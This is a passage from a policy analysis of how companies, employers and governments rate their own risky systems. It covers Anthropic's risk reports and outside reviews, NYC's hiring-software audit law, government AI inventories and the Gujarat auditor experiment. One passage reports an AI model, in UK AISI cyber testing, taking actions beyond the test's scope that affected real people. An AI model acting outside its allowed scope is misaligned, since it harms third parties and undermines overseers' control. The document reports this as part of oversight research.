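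The assessment at Anthropic in autumn 2026 went further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment beyond free use of the models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

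The terms of outside reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Its policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, so whether a review is compulsory depends partly on Anthropic's own rating. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

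Reviewers have found faults in the arguments more often than in the ratings. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", based partly on a staff survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the conclusion inadequately supported. The survey sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

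The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, may have come closest to changing a rating. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards, and published its findings on 4 August 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its risk report. The change can't be attributed to the institute alone, because Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents in July after searching its own records.

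*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that that search had missed a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review can thus improve a company's evidence before the reviewer has read any of it. But there seems to be no public case of a company moving a model across a capability threshold because of a reviewer's verdict.

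### Caution and its limits

The cautious decisions are hard to explain if companies care only about avoiding duties. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 even though it would have faced no penalty under any AI law for a lower rating, and OpenAI cancelled Astra weeks before its planned launch. Companies may benefit from some of this caution, since customers and officials value a reputation for safety, and calling a model too powerful for general release also advertises it. But the higher ratings still restricted products that people wanted to buy.

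The opposing view is strongest on automated research, where a high rating would constrain the company's own work. Biology classifiers interrupt a small share of conversations, whereas a model that crosses the research threshold could oblige Anthropic to delay development if the company believed it had a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore has a greater incentive to choose the lower tier for automated research, and it has revised that threshold more often than any other in 2026.

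In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that a leading company whose model crossed a threshold harmlessly would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also predicted that the company would treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically wasn't. This second response would prevent the worst misclassifications when the danger was obvious to the company, but it would help much less if the company's tests had underestimated the danger.

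## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since 5 July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that gives candidates for a job or promotion a score, classification or recommendation. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it need not tell anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, usually publish their ratings of frontier models, so outsiders can dispute them.

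Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses a covered tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to post a summary of the results on its website and to notify candidates. The auditor compares how the tool treats each sex and racial group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

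There are only two tiers here, covered and not covered, and the employer chooses between them.

### How much help is "substantial"

The law applies only if the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). An employer is covered if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

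Suppose a bank uses software to score CVs and gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, with 30% each for experience and an interview. The law covers the bank. An insurer that uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each isn't covered. The same software scores someone who applies to both, but only the bank has to publish an audit. Many employers have probably never assigned percentages to these factors, and outsiders couldn't see them if they had.

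The definition was contentious from the start. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights nonprofit, objected that the city's proposed rule was narrower than the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the last round of public comments and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but industry wanted to keep it, and the city did. The researchers concluded that employers have "almost-total discretion" over whether they are covered, and that job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Local Law 144 has no equivalent to the EU AI Act's requirement that providers document why they claim an exemption.

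The final rule changed what employers did. Paul White, who audits hiring software, told Fleischer-Black (*NYC AI Audit Law*) that several of his clients had shelved their audits after it came out. These clients said their recruiters were involved enough to keep the tool from replacing human judgement.

Some of them may well have been right, because the rule leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement. The lawyers Fleischer-Black interviewed were unsure about several common situations. If a tool discards hundreds of applications and leaves 30 for a recruiter to read, has the employer relied solely on the tool for the ones it discarded? One lawyer thought this was arguable. Another wondered how many knockout questions, such as whether the applicant holds a particular licence, a company can combine before the software becomes the leading factor. A third said recruiters often don't read the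 lowest-ranked applications, although employers say they don't blindly trust the scores.

An employer can lawfully redesign its hiring process by making its recruiters read every application and giving the score little weight. There is no paperwork to distinguish an employer that does this from one that falsely claims to.

### The search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They drew most of their sample from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and added leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for audit reports and notices, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, then emailed the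 employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The study therefore doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. It lists seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. It may have sent its notices to applicants by mail or email, as the law allows, and the students couldn't see those because they didn't apply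 for jobs.

Some of these are violations and others are lawful. Deciding that a tool falls outside the law could be either, depending on how the employer actually uses it.

Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check. One employer said that it used the kind of tool the law covers elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs, which is lawful and may be what the council wanted. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered, so even a published audit doesn't prove that an employer needed one.

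The share of covered employers that failed to publish an audit is very uncertain. The students and researchers found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers with openings in the city. If all 14 employers with audits were covered and the other 253 really had published nothing, the share depends on how many of the 253 used a covered tool. It would be about 18% if three did and 90% if 127 did. Nothing in the study favours either figure.

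Surveys of software use don't help much in estimating how many employers the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. But the law doesn't cover tracking software that only stores CVs, and whether it covers software that ranks them depends on how much weight the employer gives the ranking.

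In Australia, satellites recorded the cleared land even when nobody referred the clearing, so researchers could at least measure the area in dispute. Local Law 144 provides no comparable record. When a "not covered" decision goes unrecorded, researchers can't count it, let alone measure honest error or evasion.

Later searches have the same problem. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports, some posted by software vendors. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports they had found for 2023 with a report for 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, changed how much weight they gave it, ignored the yearly requirement, or posted a new report that the researchers missed.

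### Why an employer might keep an audit private

Employers that publish an audit take on a legal risk they could avoid by not publishing. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a low impact ratio against the employer, even though it isn't proof of discrimination, and neither the city nor the federal government had promised to protect employers that published one.

The ratios can also mislead when few people apply. Suppose half of the most successful group passes a test and another group has only eight applicants. If four of them pass, the ratio is 1.0, but if three pass, it is 0.75 and looks like possible discrimination. The insurer The Hartford published audits for two jobs with about 140 applications each, and ratios for some of the smallest groups were as low as 0.33. Its auditor warned that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". The city lets auditors leave out groups that make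 up less than 2% of the data, but in a pool of 140 this removes only groups of one or two people.

Employers may also struggle to get the data. They usually rent the software from a vendor, which has no duties under the law and may not want to share information about its product. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance.

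An employer that breaks the law risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single violation, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The settlement they cite, for software that rejected older applicants, was smaller, at $365,000. Their argument still holds because an employer compares the cost of a lawsuit with the fine it expects, not the maximum, and at the time they knew of no complaint to the city under the law.

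There is some evidence that employers hold back audits. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. One employer in the 2023 search had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 and didn't answer when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that remained online were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly flattering results.

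The larger collection from 2024 is less one-sided. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of its 116 audits (a report can contain several audits). The two figures measure different things, since a single low ratio among many is enough to count an audit in the 53%. But quite a few organisations evidently published unfavourable results.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo against enforcement based on "disparate impact", meaning unequal results without proof of intent. That should make federal action over a low ratio less likely. The memo doesn't stop private lawsuits, and pending cases against the software companies Workday and Eightfold could widen liability for hiring tools.

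### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP had caught about 6% of them.

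One company can have several violations, so the 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same counts. DLA Piper also reports that the city's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

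All 32 companies were in the sample because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed them as having published an audit. The review was therefore like checking only the 70 declared systems in the 1,000-system example. It found many faults in the declared tier but couldn't show how many employers had wrongly decided they weren't covered. Employers that had published nothing couldn't have been in the sample, so only those that had published an audit risked scrutiny by the review.

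DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. Complaints were unlikely to expose employers that wrongly considered themselves exempt, because those employers would have sent no notice and applicants might never learn that software had scored them. Applicants who did suspect a violation had trouble reporting it. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

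The department replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, which is a fair point. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak, because the department checks only employers with published audits and receives very few complaints, so it wouldn't see much evidence either way.

### What has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. A demonstration could show how a recruiter uses a score, which no published audit does. But the department declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding possible violations that nobody had complained about. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating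 the potential violations the auditors had found.

The department has changed more than those answers suggest. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment tools now. Companies that do so could create some of the missing records, at least internally.

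More staff won't find employers that wrongly decided they weren't covered if they keep reviewing employers that have already published audits. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion, and the bank and the insurer would both need an audit. However, employers who barely look at a score would need one too, and an employer could still fail to disclose that it has the software.

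Even under the current definition, the department could pick 100 large employers at random and ask each what hiring software it uses, what happens to low-ranked applications, and who decided whether the law applied. WilmerHale says that the commissioner has subpoena powers, which might help with employers that don't answer. Some employers would give self-serving answers, so inspectors would need to watch the software in use at a few of them. The answers would still give the city its first estimate of how often employers misjudge whether the law applies to them.

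## Government departments that score their own AI systems

A government department that rates its own software has no sales to protect and seldom risks a fine, but a lower tier still saves its staff work. In the inequality *S* > *p* × *F*, *S* is then the staff time and delay avoided, and *F* is mostly embarrassment, which can be severe. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of people whom algorithms had flagged of childcare benefit fraud, and the government set up a public register of algorithms after the scandal (DutchNews, 2024).

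Canada, the United States and the Netherlands all let public bodies classify their own AI systems. These three governments have published enough for outsiders to find gaps and contradictions, whereas in New York an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover its software leaves no record.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

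The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover matters such as the data the system uses, how it affects people and whether anyone can reverse its decisions. The mitigation questions ask about consultations, data quality, privacy, audit trails and ways to appeal.

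The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) above 75%.

Suppose a department builds a tool that sorts benefit claims by urgency, and its risk answers add up to 48 points. The department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6.

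| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 48 | 48 |
| Deduction | None | 7.2 |
| Current score | 48 | 40.8 |
| Share of 169 | 28% | 24% |
| Level | II | I |

One more point, perhaps for another consultation, moves the tool down a level. The deduction is also largest for the riskiest systems, because it is a percentage of the raw score. A system with 149 of the 169 risk points (88%) drops from Level IV to Level III if its department reports enough safeguards.

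It is reasonable to reward a department for building in an appeals process, but departments report their own safeguards. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for systems at Levels II to IV but not at Level I. A department that overstates its safeguards can therefore avoid review by an outside expert who might have noticed. The European Commission, by contrast, doesn't let safeguards lower the tier of the largest AI models.

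The instructions also tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard adds no points, but on risk questions it makes the system score as less risky. If the department in the example didn't know the answers to two questions worth three points each, its raw score would be 42 and the tool would be in Level I without any deduction. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know least. They have to repeat it before launch, which should fill some of the gaps.

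Officials can also watch the score change as they answer. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, found that only the Canadian questionnaire, of those it examined, had real-time scoring. An older version of the tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, lets people use it as many times as they need. This helps designers see which changes would make a system safer, but it also helps less honest ones see which answers to change. Departments have to publish only the final result.

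Some checks apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, privacy officials should review the assessment before publication, and the Treasury Board's digital office oversees compliance. Officials should also be ready to produce documents that support their answers.

Some low scores are plausible. Canada's employment insurance programme uses machine learning to find claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the system 30 risk points, which is 18% of the maximum and 14 points short of Level II. Its 29 mitigation points earned no deduction. An officer still does the recalculation if a client asks about the file, but this doesn't protect clients who are owed money and don't know to ask.

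### Assessments and the Canadian register

*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* (The Conversation, spring 2024) reported that departments had published only 18 assessments in the five years since the directive. They have published more since, including one from November 2024 on the Government of Canada's open-data portal for a border programme called Remote Reporting. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries.

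Eighteen assessments is a small number for 409 systems, but most of the systems may not have needed one. Only 39% of them, about 160, were in production. If a tenth of those make or support administrative decisions, 16 assessments would be due, rising to 80 if half do.

The register doesn't show which is closer. Das and colleagues report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but a system that only officials use can still affect the public. One system they cite highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. The fields they list also don't include an impact level, so readers can't tell how many systems are at Level I or Level IV, or whether a department assessed a system at all. The law professor Teresa Scassa suggested adding links to the assessments. All of them are meant to be on the open-data portal, "and some are", she writes in *Canada's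 proposed AI Register*.

The register is also a weaker check on the assessments than it appears. According to the OECD, the government assembled it from existing sources, including the assessments themselves, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. If a department never assessed a system and nobody asked about it, the system could be missing from the register too. Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register.

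A government-wide list of AI systems has existed since November 2025, so someone could now pick out the systems in production whose descriptions mention decisions about people and ask the department responsible for its assessment of each one.

### "High-impact" uses in the United States

The current American rule comes from memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the memo, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the operators and offer people a way to appeal.

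The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact has to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can overrule the decision at any time and must report it to OMB on request. The agency also has to publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

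However, the presumption covers only uses in which AI is a principal basis for a decision. An official who believes that the software merely informs a human can argue that the presumption does not apply. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, but officials themselves judge how much the human relies on the output.

A waiver, unlike a downgrade, leaves the system in the high-impact tier and excuses the agency from one or more of the duties. The Chief AI Officer must find in writing that a duty would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A downgrade takes less work and removes all the duties, which may be why waivers are so rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the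 few agencies with a waiver in use. The department had labelled the system it covered not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

The Chief AI Officer also has the job of promoting AI within the agency. An officer whose success depends on getting systems into use has a reason to accept a low risk rating, even without a profit motive.

### What the American inventory contains

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total. By Brookings' count, agencies rated 445 of the 2025 uses (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024, they put 351 uses (16.5%) in the equivalent tier.

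Part of that fall comes from a change in what NASA reports. It went from reporting 18 uses to 425, mostly by adding research projects, and has one high-impact use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 13.9%, so NASA accounts for just over a third of the fall.

Following the same systems over time is more informative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of the 207 in the upper tier in 2024, agencies kept 175 there and downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. They moved only eight uses up. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

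These downgrades may be correct. The 2024 rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is a broader test than being the principal basis for it. Software that triages threats for an FBI field office could easily influence what agents do first without being the principal basis for that decision. In that case, the government has narrowed the tier and officials have applied the new definition correctly.

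Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but determined that they were not. If all 445 high-impact uses had also been presumed high-impact, agencies rebutted the presumption about one time in five, and more often if some hadn't. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would also cover many more systems.

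Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies don't have to list certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software individually unless those uses are high-impact. An agency that underrates such a use can therefore leave it out of the detailed inventory, where an outsider might have questioned the rating.

### Relabelling around a deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI systems meet the requirements or stop using them. FedScoop found that, around that date, the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new labels exempted all three from the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four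 others out of deployment.

The timing suggests that the deadline prompted the changes, but honest officials also recheck their forms when a deadline approaches. A general office assistant is probably not the principal basis for many decisions, so the Energy Department may have been correcting a classification that was too high. Taking four systems out of use is a lawful way to comply.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes two downgrades. The department explained the first, for a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, by saying that officers use the output as an advanced search and that no decision is based mainly on it. That reasoning is debatable, since a fraud match presumably matters a lot to an applicant,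 but outsiders can at least assess it. The border agency gave no reason for the second, for a mobile identity tool for travellers, and deleted the information on safeguards that it had previously filled in.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the same department, avoided the duties in another way. It kept its licence-plate tool in the high-impact tier but moved it from deployment back to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency didn't explain the change, and it deleted the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress".

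The memo requires agencies to publish their reasons, and anyone reading the inventory can see that the border agency's explanation is missing. Readers can't tell from the inventory whether the rating was wrong or whether someone chose it to avoid work. The department also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact, so not all of its revisions lowered a rating.

### The Dutch audit

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems and estimate each one's risk tier under the EU AI Act. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 systems, of which the organisations had published only 5% in the national algorithm register. The full Dutch version, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), gives the details for the 287 systems that were in use or still experimental.

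| Organisations' own rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 |
| Limited risk | 60 |
| High risk | 30 |
| Unknown | 42 |

The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems, or 46%. They had not assessed another 81, and for 74 they didn't know whether they had. The systems they had not assessed included a third of the high-risk ones. Some said an experiment was at too early a stage, which is a fair reason if they assess the risks before launch. The deadlines for registration were still more than a year away, so the low number in the register doesn't prove that any organisation broke the rules.

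Three organisations rated software that compares fingerprints, and each chose a different tier: minimal, limited or high. The ratings may all be correct, because the Act's tiers depend on the use, as the auditors point out, and unlocking a staff door is different from identifying a suspect. If the organisations used the software for the same purpose, at least two of the ratings are wrong.

The Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems low, because a high-risk rating brings strict requirements. It inferred this from the rules and did not identify any organisation that had done so. All the figures are self-reported, and the auditors did not check whether any rating was correct. In a later presentation, van Noordt (2024) said more tentatively that there "might be" an incentive to downplay the risk.

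The auditors' figures allow a rough test of that incentive. An organisation that builds a system usually bears most of the Act's duties, so it has more to gain from a low rating than one that buys a finished product. Yet the organisations rated 17 of their 115 in-house systems as high-risk (15%), compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%). In-house systems may be riskier, since a ministry is more likely to buy transcription software than a tool for predicting fraud. Still, organisations were willing to rate systems they had built as high-risk, at least when the duties were years away.

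Some of the errors look like misunderstandings. One organisation had put simple AI in the minimal tier and advanced image and text processing in the limited tier. It expected to change several ratings once it classified its systems properly. Sophistication is the wrong test, because a crude benefits model can do more harm than a sophisticated translation tool.

The government has since paid more attention to the register. The interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament about whether to make registration a legal duty, puts the number of entries at 1,000. These include ordinary algorithms as well as AI, so the figure isn't comparable with the 5%. The Ministry of General Affairs told the lower house that it had assessed all the algorithms it uses, found one "impactful" and published it. In reply to questions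 about the audit, ministers told the lower house that weighing the risks would become compulsory for high-risk systems, but that duty won't apply to a system that its owner has wrongly rated as minimal risk.

### Convenience and intent

None of these three governments sells its software, yet all of them have missing assessments or ratings that are hard to reconcile. Removing the profit motive evidently doesn't make self-assessment reliable. It is much harder to tell how much of the problem comes from officials who want to save work, because the inventory entry would look the same whether an overworked official picked the lower tier without much thought or a cynical one picked it on purpose.

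Saved drafts of a rating would be better evidence than the published version. If a Canadian official answered the questionnaire, got Level II, changed three answers and got Level I, the drafts would show which answers changed and when. An investigator could then check whether the system had changed too.

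## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

The usual remedy for a self-assessment that people don't trust is an outside auditor. But New York's employers hire the auditors who test their hiring software, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomised trial there that changed who chose and paid the auditors.

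### The ordinary system

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But audit prices were suspiciously low. Most plants in the study made textiles, and auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), yet plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too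 inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

### The reform

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four elements:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
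- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the colleges arrived unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

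Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. That made it possible to compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. In the back-checks, 59% did, so auditors had missed at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%.

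The auditors' particulate readings also bunched just below the limit. About 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Much of the bunching therefore came from invented readings rather than real cuts in emissions. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

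Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the reform changed how the same firms behaved, and didn't just attract honest ones.

Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

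The share of readings within the limits hardly rose because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They had the most reason to, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half. In the deterrence inequality, honest audits raised *p* for every offender, but *F* was large only for the worst. An AI regulator that rarely punishes anyone could get more accurate audits from the same reform without any change in what companies do.

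### Why the elements can't be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 80% drop came from random assignment and how much from the back-checks or the higher pay.

Pollution figures in audits of plants under the new rules had been falling, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Figures from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that the new pay made auditors more truthful, but it began for all of them at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old rules reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

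Duflo and colleagues argue that each element of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still get work, even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Lawmakers who adopted central payment but let companies pick their auditors could not count on results like the trial's.

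The researchers estimate a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### What extra inspections achieved

At the same time, the same team ran another experiment on the regulator's own inspectors, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). In a sample of 960 plants, they doubled the inspection rate for one group and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. According to the 2014 working paper, inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations. Yet compliance rose only slightly.

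The likely reason is that the extra visits were assigned at random rather than aimed at the dirtiest plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a simulation that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In the 2014 version, they also found that an extra inspection cost a plant, on average, only about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters that faced serious penalties.

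Random back-checks worked, at least as part of a package, while random inspections did little. A back-check tests an auditor who may cover 15 plants, so one random visit puts all 15 reports at risk of being checked. An inspection tests only one plant, and a randomly chosen plant is usually not among the worst. Random visits are still useful because, unlike targeted ones, they give an unbiased estimate of how many offenders the regulator is missing.

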